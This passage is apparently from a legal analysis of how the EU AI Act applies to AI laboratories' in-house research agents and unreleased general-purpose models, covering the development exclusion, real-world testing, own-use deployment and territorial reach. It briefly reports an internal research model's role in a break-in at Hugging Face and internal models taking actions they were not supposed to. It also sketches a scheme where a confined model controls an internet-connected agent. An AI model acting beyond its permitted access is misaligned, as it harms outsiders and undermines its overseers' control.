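A laboratory could reasonably reply that Article 2(8) excludes any development activity regarding an unreleased model, whoever or whatever carries it out. An agent that writes training code for a successor model is developing that model. If the Act does not apply to that activity, it should not be able to regulate how the laboratory runs the agent during it. Recital 25 cannot change this, because it is only a recital. This reply also fits the recital's aim of not undermining research and development.

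The laboratory is right that writing the training code is development of the successor, whether a person or an agent writes it. The Act could not, for example, start regulating the choice of the successor's training data merely because an agent made the choice. But running the agent is both development of the successor and use of the agent. Article 2(8) excludes the activity as development of the successor, for a period that depends on when the successor is released. That date is unrelated to whether the agent is already in service.

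The laboratory's reading would also have strange results. Article 5 bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. If the Act excluded every tool used in development, the ban would not apply to a laboratory that used such software on its engineers to decide who should work on which part of the successor. If the laboratory answered that managing staff is not development, it would have to distinguish tools that do the development from tools that only support it, and Article 2(8) gives no basis for that distinction. The Act would also cover a coding agent bought from another company when a bank used it to maintain its website, but not when an AI company used it to build a model.

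The laboratory's reading also creates a problem with Article 2(6), the scientific-research exclusion. An agent that did only AI research would be outside the Act even if it was not made solely for science, so the strict conditions of Article 2(6) would matter mainly for AI used in other fields, such as chemistry or astronomy.

Recital 25 alone does not refute the laboratory's argument. A chemist's AI tool is used in research, but not in research regarding AI, so Article 2(8) could never exclude it. Even if the laboratory were right, then, the recital's sentence on research tools would still have a purpose. However, that sentence refers to "any research and development activity", which naturally includes research on AI.

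The laboratory's argument is most persuasive for AI that exists only as part of a training process. During post-training, many laboratories use a reward model to score another model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. The reward model is an instrument, but its only role is to help produce the successor, so it is easier to regard its operation as purely development of the successor. A general research agent that moves between projects, fixes software and plans experiments is less closely tied to any one model. For that kind of agent, the better reading distinguishes the object of research from the instrument used to carry it out, although no court appears to have confirmed this.

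### Testing in real-world conditions

Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", even when the AI system is the object of research. Article 3(57) defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment", done to gather reliable data and to check that the system conforms with the Act. Such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60.

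Article 57 provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Article 60 covers tests outside sandboxes, for which the company needs a plan that describes, among other things, the test's aims, methods, duration, location and monitoring. The Act also provides for informed consent from the people taking part. The bans in Article 5 apply throughout.

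These conditions were written for high-risk systems. Article 60 originally covered systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The EU's amending regulation extended it to systems in certain regulated products. A new Article 60a allows member states to set up their own frameworks for testing AI in a second group of products, which includes vehicles and aircraft.

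AI research is not one of the areas in Annex III, so research agents will usually not be high-risk. Article 2(8) removes all real-world testing from the exclusion, but Article 60 provides a procedure only for testing high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Wernick and Meding describe the exception as applying to real-world tests of high-risk AI. If that is right, a laboratory could test an ordinary research agent anywhere and remain within the exclusion. But Article 2(8) contains no such limit. Read literally, it brings the trial under the Act, and the laboratory would have few duties for a system that is not high-risk but would still have to respect the Act's bans. It also could not use Article 60 to ensure that the trial did not count as putting the agent into service.

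A sandbox could fill part of this gap. The 2026 amendment allows but does not require the AI Office to establish one at Union level for systems it supervises, including those that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. Many research agents are built this way.

### From a silent hospital system to an agent on the internet

The Act does not define "real-world conditions" separately. Meszaros and colleagues use a hospital to show why this matters. In their clear case, a doctor treating a patient cannot rely on a system's recommendations while the system is still under the development exclusion. They then imagine a system in a hospital room that records conversations, diagnoses and patient data and sends them to the developer's laboratory, but shows no output to anyone at the hospital.

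In their view, whether the work counts as real-world testing depends on the system's intended purpose. If the system is meant to help with diagnosis, running it silently on real patients may already test it for that purpose, and the safeguards for real-world testing may apply. If the developer is only checking the hardware, the data connection or the effect of background noise, the work may still be ordinary development. Two identical devices in the same room could therefore fall under different rules, and patients could not tell which rules applied to which device.

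An AI laboratory can run an agent in much the same way. It might let the agent read the company's current code and propose changes that nobody uses, so that researchers can compare them with what the engineers did. By analogy with the hospital, this might count as real-world testing, because the agent is working on live material and doing the task for which the laboratory built it. However, the hospital system records information about patients, while the agent works on the company's own code.

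The argument that the testing takes place in real-world conditions is stronger once the agent can change the live code. The definition refers to a "laboratory or *otherwise* simulated environment", and the word "otherwise" suggests that a laboratory counts because tests there are kept apart from ordinary life, not because a company calls itself one. A copy of the code on an isolated machine is kept apart in this way, but the live code that runs the company's training and products is not, since mistakes there have real consequences.

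An agent on the open internet can affect people who have never heard of the experiment, for example by sending requests to other organisations' servers or publishing software that strangers install. A test with that kind of access is hard to describe as simulated. The case is harder when an agent is supposed to attack a simulated network but reaches real computers because somebody configured the test incorrectly. The definition requires a certain aim, and the laboratory never aimed to test outside the simulation. However, the location of the test is a matter of fact, and the safeguards would offer little protection if a developer's error could stop them from applying.

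The definition also describes real-world testing as temporary and includes checking conformity with the Act among its aims. An agent that works on the company's code every day is not there temporarily, and the company runs it to get work done, so this use is probably not "testing in real world conditions". The exclusion still does not cover the agent, because ordinary work is not research regarding the agent either.

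A laboratory could try to exploit the narrow definition by running a real-world trial of an agent without checking whether the agent complied with the Act. It could then argue that the trial was still excluded development because it lacked one of the aims the definition requires. Courts would have good reason to reject this argument, since it would give developers who skip the compliance check more freedom than those who do it.

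Meszaros and colleagues list other ways a company might try to disguise real-world tests. One is to call an environment simulated while regularly feeding it live data. In an AI laboratory, this could be a simulated software company that receives fresh copies of real code and customer requests. Another is to split a system into parts and declare only one of them. A laboratory might do this by giving a simple agent access to the internet while a more capable model, officially confined to an isolated machine, controls it.

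They think such schemes are unlikely to succeed, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the Union. The outcome is less certain in their offshore example, where a Belgian company trains a model and hires an Indian company to test it on patients in India. Those patients are not in the Union, so whether the Act applies might depend on whether the results sent back to Belgium count as output used there.

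### Cases A to C under the development exclusion

In Case A, the laboratory's research agents run on a model that it already sells in the Union. The excluded period for that model is over, so further tests of it are excluded only if they are part of developing a new model. Work on its successor is excluded until release, but the agents are tools for that work, and Article 2(8) does not exempt them. If the laboratory builds a new agent system around the old model, it can still rely on the exclusion while it tries out that system on practice tasks, but not for a coding agent that its customers already use.

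In Case B, the agents run on a new model for five months before the laboratory releases it. Neither the new model nor its successor is on the market, so the exclusion covers further training and evaluation of the new model and all work on building its successor. Whether the exclusion also covers using the agents to do that work is a separate question, but such use can be hard to separate from testing them. The laboratory learns how well the new model performs from each day of the agents' real work, so it could describe the whole five months as a test.

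One way to check that description is to look at what happens to the agents' output. Engineers who score the code and throw it away are testing the agent, but if they add it to the successor's training software, they are also using the agent for its purpose, however much they learn. A test normally ends once the researchers have their answer, so the work becomes harder to call a test if they keep assigning new tasks after that. The excluded period ends in any event when the laboratory releases the model, but the release does not retroactively bring the earlier training under the Act.

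In Case C, the laboratory never releases the model. The more natural reading of "prior to" is that it covers the time during which neither release nor first use has happened. On that reading, research on the model itself could stay excluded for years. The words could also mean that the exclusion applies only if a release eventually follows, but then a company that scrapped a failed prototype would lose the exclusion because the prototype had failed, which makes little sense for a rule meant to protect experiments.

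The exclusion would cover training and testing the model, but not the model's daily work on its successors. The excluded period may also end before any sale, because the laboratory's own use may put an agent system into service. The distinction between the model as the object of research and as an instrument for it is hardest to apply if the model also helps to train itself, since the same work is then both research on the model and use of it.

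## When a laboratory's own use puts an AI system into service

A laboratory can bring its research agents under the Act without selling them to anyone. Under Article 3(11), supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose" puts it into service, which ends the development exclusion for that system. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the July 2026 amendment did not change this definition.

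The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices treat in-house development and deployment as putting into service, alongside supply to outsiders, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. That reading is not binding, but it matters beyond the bans because Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" for the whole Act. It is harder to say when staff stop testing an agent and start using it, and whether they use it "in the Union" if it runs in an American data centre.

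### The argument and the objections to it

The argument that a laboratory puts a research agent into service by giving it to staff has five premises, each open to an objection:

1. The agent is an AI system. A laboratory could object that its engineers rewrite the agent every day, so there is no fixed system to put into service. But the Act's definition does not require a system to stay the same, and Pistillo points out that it also makes no distinction between internal and external systems.
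2. The laboratory is the agent's provider. A provider puts a system into service "under its own name or trademark", and an in-house agent may carry neither. This objection is thin, because the phrase helps to identify the responsible company, and here there is only one candidate.
3. Giving staff access to the agent is a supply for the laboratory's own use. The objection is that nobody can supply something to themselves.
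4. When staff start working with the agent, they use it for its intended purpose. The laboratory may answer that they are only testing it, or that it built the agent for customers.
5. They use it in the Union. The laboratory may answer that the agent runs on computers in Texas.

If all five premises hold, the laboratory has put the agent into service, and the Act applies unless the agent qualifies for the scientific-research exclusion. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reaches the same conclusion as Pistillo. The two texts are too similar to count as independent opinions.

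### Supplying a system to oneself

The Act does not define "supply". The European Commission (2022) discusses the word in its Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules. Under the guide, making a product available on the market requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right. A laboratory's engineers use the agent on their employer's behalf and receive no right in it, so on this definition the laboratory has not supplied it.

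But if a supply always needed two parties, as the objection assumes, the words "for own use" in Article 3(11) would have no effect, because a company does not make agreements with itself. The guide's two-party rule concerns making products available on the market. The guide treats putting into service separately, and there an employer who provides a product for employees puts it into service when the employees first use it.

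EU product law has long covered goods that manufacturers make for their own use. The European Commission gives machinery, measuring instruments and civil explosives as examples. A factory that builds a press for its own production line can therefore have duties under the machinery rules without ever selling it. A research agent that a laboratory builds for its own engineers is in much the same position.

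Pistillo reaches this result by equating "supply" with "making available", so that a laboratory supplies the agent by making it available to itself. This reading is risky because it invites the objection that making available requires two parties. Relying on the words "for own use" and on the guide's rule about employees is safer.

The objection also disappears if one company in a corporate group develops the agent and another group company's staff use it. The two companies are separate legal persons, so the developer supplies the system directly to a deployer. Article 3(11) covers that supply without relying on own use.

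### First use and intended purpose

Under the European Commission's guide, a product is put into service when the end user first uses it in the Union for its intended purpose. A lift is put into service when first use becomes possible. Article 3(11) refers to supply "for first use", which could likewise mean that a laboratory puts an agent into service on the day it opens access, before anyone has given the agent a task. In a busy laboratory, first use will usually follow soon after access opens.

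A laboratory has more room to dispute the purpose requirement. The Act defines intended purpose by reference to the provider's own documents, so a laboratory whose in-house agent has no sales material and very little documentation could claim that the agent has no intended purpose in the legal sense.

Pistillo answers in a footnote that if a provider intended to deploy a system internally, internal deployment is arguably its intended purpose. The European Commission's Blue Guide supports this reading because it also counts the ordinary use that follows from a product's design and construction as intended use. An agent with access to the laboratory's code and training computers is plainly built to work on them. If only a written purpose counted, a company could use a system internally without legally putting it into service, simply by writing nothing down.

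A laboratory has a better argument if it intends to sell the agent. It can then say that the intended purpose is use by customers, and that its engineers are only checking whether the product is ready. This argument could fit Case B, where the laboratory later releases the model.

However, the research agent and the later product are often different systems built on the same model. The research agent may be able to start training runs and read unpublished results, which no customer's version could do. In that case its purpose is in-house research, whatever the laboratory plans for the model. If staff and customers will use the same coding assistant, the laboratory can more plausibly describe the staff's work as a trial, but only while it really is one.

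### When a trial becomes service

Under the European Commission's guide to EU product rules, a manufacturer does not place a product on the market by handing over pre-production units for testing or validation while they are still at the manufacturing stage. Operating a product at a trade fair under controlled conditions, with expert operators and limits on public contact, does not count either. These rules concern placing products on the market, not own use, but the same reasoning suggests that an engineer's first experiments with an agent do not put it into service.

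"The stage of manufacture" is hard to apply to software because laboratories keep changing their agents. But the guide's rule depends on why the manufacturer hands over the unit as well as on whether the unit is finished. An unfinished agent that staff receive to do their work has not been handed over for testing or validation, even if the laboratory claims that manufacture never ends and that thousands of employees are testing a permanent prototype.

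The Act does not say how to tell a trial from service. Its definitions suggest some observable signs, but these are inferences from the text and not a legal test:

- **Reliance on the output.** Engineers keep the agent's code, or act on its experimental results without repeating the work. If switching the agent off would delay the next model, the laboratory is using it for its purpose.
- **The number and kind of users.** A trial needs only enough people to answer its questions. Opening the agent to the whole research organisation, and especially to people who have no part in building it, looks more like supply to end users.
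- **Written instructions for use.** Article 3(15) defines these as information that tells the deployer about a system's intended purpose and proper use. An internal page explaining which jobs to give the agent comes close to this. A form for reporting faults does not.
- **No test plan.** Not every in-house trial needs the kind of plan that the Act requires for some real-world tests, but a laboratory that cannot say what it is testing, or when it will finish, has a weak claim to be testing at all.

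Reliance should probably count most, because it is the hardest to disguise. A laboratory can write a test plan that never ends or avoid writing down its instructions. The number of users is also an unreliable sign, because a start-up's only agent may have three users and still do most of the company's programming.

By these signs, the leading laboratories' main agents are well past the trial stage. Anthropic, for instance, could not easily call Claude an experiment when Claude writes most of the code the company merges.

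Snapshots of a model still in training are a less clear case. Anthropic deployed its Claude Opus 4.6 snapshots for "provisional internal use and evaluation", in the words Pistillo quotes. "Provisional" and "evaluation" suggest a trial, but "use" and the growing uptake suggest service. Anthropic may have put the agents built on these snapshots into service at some point during those weeks without anyone at the company deciding to.

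If every new snapshot also counted as a new system with its own trial period, a laboratory could replace its agent every fortnight and never reach the end of a trial. Under the European Commission's guide, updated software counts as a new product if the update changes its functions, type or performance in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, the update also changes the hazard, and the company makes the product available or puts it into service.

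A much more capable snapshot might meet those conditions, but the laboratory would gain little. If the updated agent is the same system, it is already in service. If it is a new system, the laboratory puts it into service as soon as staff rely on it for real work, and only actual testing before then could fall under the development exclusion.

So in Case B, the five months would probably consist of a fairly short trial followed by a long period of service. Case C is easier, because a laboratory that permanently keeps a model in-house to do research cannot claim that it is preparing the agents for customers. How putting these agents into service affects the model inside them is a separate question, which depends on when a model counts as placed on the market.

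### The laboratory as deployer

The Act can also apply to a laboratory as a deployer. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers that "have their place of establishment or are located within the Union". The definition of a deployer depends on use under one's own authority and does not mention supply, first use or intended purpose. A laboratory that persuaded a court that it had never "supplied" the agent to itself could still be the agent's deployer.

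This departs from ordinary product law. According to the European Commission's guide, the EU's product rules give end users no responsibilities and generally do not cover what they do with a product after receiving it. The AI Act does give professional users duties, although fewer than it gives providers.

Pistillo notes that the definition of a deployer does not restrict the kind of use. He also points to the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which asks providers to describe how a model has been used, including to develop other models. The code offers only modest support, since it concerns models and cannot change the Act's definitions. But the ordinary meaning of "using" is wide enough on its own to include having an agent work on training software.

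The main difficulty is that the Commission's guidelines on banned practices define "use" more narrowly. According to Paul, Weiss' summary, the word covers any use after a system has been placed on the market or put into service. If the same limit applied to deployers, a laboratory could become a deployer only after somebody had placed the agent on the market or put it into service, so this route would no longer be independent of those steps.

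Article 3(4), which defines deployers, contains no such limit. A court does not need to add one to protect experiments, because Article 2(8) already excludes testing and development before a system is put into service. The two readings differ mainly for an agent that does real work but that nobody has supplied in the legal sense. Under the Act's wording, the company using such an agent is a deployer.

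The deployer route matters most for laboratories that run agents they did not build. If a laboratory in Berlin buys a coding agent and uses it to develop its own model, the seller is the provider and the laboratory is the deployer. The laboratory cannot argue that the agent is still in development, because the agent is already on the market.

Pistillo also suggests that a foreign company's staff in the Union could qualify as deployers themselves. This is less convincing for ordinary employees. They decide what to type, but they use the agent under the authority of their employer, which can withdraw the agent or change the rules for its use.

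### Why in-house use is not placing on the market

Pistillo constructs a more ambitious argument from the Act's definitions, under which in-house use would count as placing the agent on the market. Placing on the market requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation includes use in a trader's own business. On this reading, a laboratory that gives an agent to its engineers could be making it available on the market for business use.

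But the European Commission's Blue Guide also states that a company does not place a product on the market by making it for its own use, unless the law in question covers own use. The AI Act covers own use through the separate concept of putting into service, so a supporter of the argument could claim that the exception applies. But if own use already counted as placing on the market, the reference to own use in Article 3(11) would be almost redundant.

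Pistillo sees this weakness. On the broad reading, he writes, the only remaining difference would be that placing on the market requires a business context and putting into service does not. He also notes that Article 3(11) refers to use "in the Union", whereas the definition of making available refers to use "on the Union market". A system that an engineer uses at a desk in Dublin is used in the Union, even if it is not offered on the market there.

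He finds some support in the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. That example concerns models, not systems. The broad reading is also unnecessary for a research agent, since "putting into service" covers own use directly.

### American agents and the Union

Many research agents belong to American companies and run on computers in the United States, so whether the Act applies may depend more often on location than on supply or purpose. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers wherever they have their headquarters, but Article 3(11) requires that own use be "in the Union". Pistillo considers it unclear how courts will read those words.

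They could refer to where the computers are or to where the people using the agent are. The Blue Guide supports the second reading, because the European Commission ties putting into service there to first use "within the Union by the end user". According to the law firm Noerr, the 2022 edition defines an end user as a person or company resident or established in the Union. On this reading, an engineer in Paris who directs an agent running on computers in Texas is using it in the Union.

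That reading also fits Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign systems whose output somebody uses in the Union. The rule is useful when people abroad operate the system and send only the results to the Union. If the location of the computers determined where a system was used, a company could move a European office's software to servers in another country and argue that none of the office's staff used AI in the Union.

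If a laboratory in San Francisco has no employees in the Union and shares none of its agents' work with anyone there, the Act does not cover the agents, even if they do most of the laboratory's research. The laboratory does not use the agents in the Union and is not a deployer located there, and nobody in the Union uses their output. If the agents did the same work for engineers in Paris, they would be in service.

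The laboratory may still sell the successor model to European customers. It is more natural to say that these customers use the finished product, which has to meet its own requirements, than that they use the output of the agents that wrote part of its training code. The second reading is arguable, but it would bring almost any foreign company that programs with AI and sells its software in the Union under the Act for its programming tools. No court appears to have ruled on how far "output" extends along such a chain.

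The strongest case for applying the Act to an American laboratory arises when its staff in the Union use the agents, for example when engineers at a Dublin office give them tasks. If the engineers work for a subsidiary, the parent company supplies the agents to a deployer established in the Union. If they work directly for the American company, it has supplied the agents for its own use in the Union, and it is arguably also a deployer "located" there.

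The Act sets no minimum number of users. On a literal reading, one researcher working from Lisbon could be enough to put a system into service, although one person's access would be easier to describe as a trial. It is also unclear how much of the laboratory's activity would then come under the Act. Rules about how a provider builds a system are difficult to confine to one office, because everyone uses the same system, but rules about how a deployer uses it could apply to staff in Dublin and not to engineers in San Francisco.

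**Staff in the Union who receive only the output.** The laboratory might instead bar its European staff from the agents and send them only the results. Pistillo describes a foreign company that develops an agent abroad, runs it there to speed up AI research, and shares the output with staff in the Union, who use it in their work. Article 2(1)(c) then covers the company as provider and deployer, even though it has not put the agent into service in the Union.

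Under Recital 12, output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Code and experimental reports count as content, and a proposal for the next training run is a recommendation. The rule therefore seems to cover a Dublin team that builds on code the agents wrote in Texas. Whether it applies becomes less certain as people rework the material. If an American engineer reads an agent's report, runs her own experiment and sends Dublin her conclusions, the Dublin team is arguably using her work rather than the agent's.

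**A laboratory established in the Union.** Finally, the laboratory could be a French company that rents computers in Texas. The computers' location doesn't matter under Article 2(1)(b), which depends only on where the deployer is established or located. If the company's engineers work in Paris, it has also put the agents into service for its own use in the Union.

The two routes can lead to different results if the French company does all its research from an office in California. It is still a deployer established in the Union, and Article 2(1)(b) does not require the use to take place there. But it may not have put the agents into service "in the Union", because nobody there uses them. Unless its staff in France use the output, it could then have a deployer's duties but not a provider's, even though it built the agents itself.

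### Recital 22 and circumvention

Recital 22 explains why the Act covers foreign AI systems based on where their output will be used. In its example, a company in the Union contracts with a company abroad for work that a high-risk AI system will carry out. The foreign company could process data from the Union and return the results without marketing the system, putting it into service or using it in the Union. To prevent companies from avoiding the Act this way, the recital extends it to foreign providers and deployers to the extent that they intend the output for use in the Union.

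A laboratory could create a similar arrangement internally. Suppose its Dublin engineers lose access to the agents but can email tasks to a colleague in San Francisco, who runs the agents and sends back the code. The engineers get nearly the same service. They may no longer be using the agents in the Union, but the company clearly intends them to use the output there, so Article 2(1)(c) should apply.

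The recital also gives laboratories an argument for a narrower rule. The article requires only that the output "is used" in the Union, whereas the recital refers to output intended for use there. If an American engineer pastes an agent's summary into a message that a colleague in Dublin happens to read and use, the Act applies under the article's literal wording, but the recital suggests that it should not. A recital cannot add a condition that the article lacks, though a court may use it to avoid such a far-reaching result. The recital's words "to the extent" also support applying the Act only to the work that the laboratory sends to Europe, rather than to everything its agents do.

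A laboratory that keeps its agents, their users and their output outside the Union is not circumventing the Act in the sense of Recital 22, because it has not disguised any use there. It can still sell the successor in the Union, subject to the rules for the successor. An American laboratory can therefore avoid the rules for AI systems in its research, but only if it keeps its European staff away from both the agents and their output. That becomes difficult once agents write most of the company's code.

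## When an unreleased general-purpose model counts as placed on the market

Under Article 2(1)(a), putting a research agent into service brings the agent under the Act, but the general-purpose model inside it is covered only if it is placed on the market. A laboratory that has never offered a model to anyone outside can therefore accept that the Act covers its agents and still deny that it has any duties as the model's provider.

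In practice, the duties for providers of general-purpose models matter more than those for providers of AI systems. A research agent is rarely a high-risk system, so its provider has few duties under the system rules, but the provider of a highly capable general-purpose model must assess and reduce the model's risks.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house. She starts with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Whether the Act covers such a model depends mainly on one definition and a few sentences in recital 97.

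### The exception for models used in research

Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. While a model is within this exception, none of the duties for general-purpose models should apply to it.

A laboratory would argue that a model is "used for research" when its research agents run on it. Recital 97 is stricter than the article because it limits the exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. If the legal department also used the model to draft contracts, the laboratory would lose the exception under the recital's wording but could still claim it under the article's.

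The exception ends when the laboratory places the model on the market, so the exception cannot be used to determine when that happens. If internal use can count as placing the model on the market, the exception ends on the day that use begins. Otherwise, it could last for as long as the laboratory keeps the model to itself.

It does, however, rule out the extreme reading that every research use places a model on the market. On that reading, no model could be used for research before it was placed on the market, and the exception would cover nothing. Anyone who thinks internal research can count as placing a model on the market must therefore accept that some of it does not. One way is to apply the exception to training, evaluation and trials of the model, but not to its daily use on other projects.

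The European Commission does not seem to think that the exception suspends every duty until release. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, which gives it its general abilities. Before that run, the provider should estimate how much computation the training will take. If the total will exceed 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. This is because the duty to notify under Article 52(1) can arise as soon as the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold.

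On a literal reading of Article 3(63), a model in that position is not yet a general-purpose AI model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the AI Office had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the final guidelines contain no significant explanation.

A laboratory might also argue that its in-house model is too specialised to be general-purpose. Under the European Commission's indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that meets this test is still not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) suggested that a model trained only on computer code might be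 narrow in this sense, but the final guidelines drop that example and count code as text. A research agent usually has to read papers, plan experiments, and write reports and code, so the argument would rarely succeed. The small model in Case D, however, may well fall below the compute threshold.

### The conflicting sentences in recital 97

According to recital 97, if the provider of a general-purpose model builds it into its own AI system and then markets the system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A research agent is a system built on a model, so a laboratory that puts its own agent into service would also place the underlying model on the market.

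Pistillo finds this the more persuasive way to bring internal models under the Act. He argues that a laboratory can do little with a model before building it into a system, because a model that automates research needs tools, computing power and access to the company's code. His example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that runs on the company's Gemini models. Google says AlphaEvolve made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. On this argument, only a model not yet built into a working system would remain outside the Act, and laboratories normally build their models into systems before release.

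Under the next sentence of the recital, however, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that they are "not essential for providing a product or a service" to others and that the use does not affect people's rights. A research agent could therefore fall under the integration sentence while its provider claimed the exemption for internal processes.

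The two sentences can be read as a rule and an exception. On this reading, if a company trains a general-purpose model and uses it only to summarise its own meetings, it has put a system into service, so the model counts as placed on the market. But the company is exempt from the duties because its customers do not depend on the summaries. The words "in any case" support giving the exception priority.

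The recital adds that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do. If this limits the exemption in the previous sentence, the exemption does not cover the most capable models. A leading laboratory whose agents run on such a model would then be unable to claim the exemption by showing that its internal processes were inessential.

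The better reading is that the internal-process exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. The laboratory could argue that "relevant obligations" means only those that already apply, and that a model it has never marketed has none, but then the word "always" would add nothing to the sentence. The better reading still does not settle whether the laboratory has placed the model on the market.

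### What the guidelines say about internal processes

The European Commission gives nine examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market. Eight involve making the model available to others, for instance through a programming interface, a download or a chatbot. The ninth covers a model used for internal processes that either are "essential for providing a product or service" to others or "affect the rights of natural persons in the Union".

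Pistillo quotes only the words "used for internal processes" from this example and omits the conditions. The full example gives much less support to the idea that all in-house use counts as placing a model on the market. It is close to the reverse of the exemption in recital 97, which requires that the process not be essential and that nobody's rights be affected. Under the guidelines, internal use that fails either condition places the model on the market.

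The guidelines nevertheless go further than recital 97. The recital's sentence on internal processes only removes obligations for certain uses, and it does not follow that every other use places a model on the market. The Commission has turned the limits of this exemption into a test for whether a model has been placed on the market. Its example also does not mention integration, though the guidelines separately quote the recital's sentence on integration as a special case.

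The AI Office's consultation document of April 2025 quoted the recital's conflicting sentences without explaining how they fit together, and its list of examples did not include internal use. The European Commission added the internal-process example in the July version and repeats it in its *General FAQ*.

There is no firm evidence that the European Commission has revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Their official page gives a single publication date, 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, but may have meant 18 July 2025. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the July 2026 amendment left the Act's core requirements unchanged, so it did not obviously require a new version of the guidelines.

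### Is building the successor "essential"?

Suppose a laboratory's agents only help to build the successor to their underlying model, and the laboratory intends to sell that successor. Under the Commission's test, the laboratory has placed the agents' model on the market if building the successor is an internal process "essential for providing a product" to third parties.

The argument for treating an unreleased model as placed on the market when it is used to develop its successor is that a company cannot sell a model it has not built, so building the successor is essential to providing it. The exemption in recital 97 also seems meant for incidental uses, such as summarising meetings, that have little to do with what the company sells. Research on a successor is not "purely internal" in the same way, because its result eventually leaves the company as a product.

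A laboratory would focus on the word "providing". A company provides a product when it supplies customers, and it has nothing to supply while the successor model is still in training. It may never release that model. If a process counted merely because a future product depended on it, recruitment and payroll would count too, and the exemption would cover very little.

The laboratory can also argue from the structure of the Act. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. It would be odd if product development, the most obvious kind of development, were enough to place a model on the market. This argument is weaker if the exclusion covers only research in which the model is developed or tested, and not research that the model carries out on something else.

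### The present product and the next one

One workable distinction is between running a current product and creating the next one. Suppose the laboratory uses an unreleased model to check every prompt sent to its public chatbot and block dangerous requests. Customers never interact with that model directly, but the laboratory may be unable to offer the chatbot safely without it. The screening is therefore a process essential for providing a service. A model that designs experiments for next year's chatbot is less directly involved in serving customers, and "providing" describes its use much less well.

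A laboratory's agents often do both. They may repair the software behind a public chatbot and also work on the training code for its successor. Anthropic's figure for Claude's share of merged code covers the whole company, so it presumably includes code for products already on sale. If the unreleased model does any essential work on a current product, the laboratory cannot avoid the Commission's test on the ground that most of the model's other work is research.

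Updates make the distinction even harder to draw. Under the European Commission's guidelines, anything the provider does to develop a model after its large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. Agents that prepare an improved version of a model customers already use are therefore working on an existing product, while agents that prepare a separate pre-training run are creating a new one. A customer who pays for access to a company's newest model may see no difference, and the laboratory might have trouble explaining why only one kind of work was essential to the service.

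### Whether it matters how much the agents do

The guidelines require the process to be essential, not the model. On that wording, it would not help a laboratory to argue that its unreleased model is not essential because another model, or human engineers, could do the same work. There is some evidence that models can be replaced in this way. When OpenAI restricted the use of Astra in August 2026, computing power assigned to other models rose enough to make up most of the drop.

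Taken literally, this would also make the agents' share of the work irrelevant. A model that wrote a few lines of the successor's training code would count as used for an essential process, just as one that wrote all of it would. A court might reasonably find this excessive and require a significant contribution from the model. The share would then matter, and a laboratory whose agents did most of the work could hardly call their contribution incidental.

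Even full automation would not settle the dispute over "providing". If developing a future product is not part of providing one, that should hold whether people or agents do the development. Automation may still weaken the distinction between developing and providing by shortening the time between models. If agents improved the model behind a subscription service every few days, development would become difficult to separate from running the service.

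The condition about people's rights can apply even if the research is not essential. Most experiments on neural networks affect nobody outside the laboratory, but an agent that reads users' conversations to select training data may affect their right to data protection. The Hugging Face incident shows that an internal research model can also affect outsiders through actions it was not supposed to take. A single accident might not be enough to say that the whole research process affects people's rights. That would be easier to argue if a laboratory continued the same kind of work after repeated incidents had exposed people's personal data.

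### Can a recital extend the Act to these models?

Much of the case for covering unreleased models depends on a recital, and a recital cannot widen an article. Pistillo relies on this limit when he rejects a broad exemption for researchers based on recital 109. To support his use of recital 97, he cites *Casa Fleischhandels*, a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that a recital may help interpret a legal rule. In the same passage, the Court added that a recital cannot itself be such a rule.

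The integration sentence explains the articles well enough when a laboratory sells a chatbot. Under Article 3(10), making a model available includes supplying it for use, and the chatbot's customers use the model even though they never receive the model file.

The sentence is harder to justify when a laboratory puts an agent into service for its own engineers, because nobody outside the company gets access to the model. The words "should be considered to be placed on the market" then seem to create an additional rule. Article 2(1)(a) also covers both placing on the market and putting into service for systems, but in the same clause covers only placing on the market for models. If the legislature wanted putting a model into service to count, it could easily have said so there. Pistillo suggests, more speculatively, that the legislature may have thought this unnecessary because the integration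 rule already covered these models.

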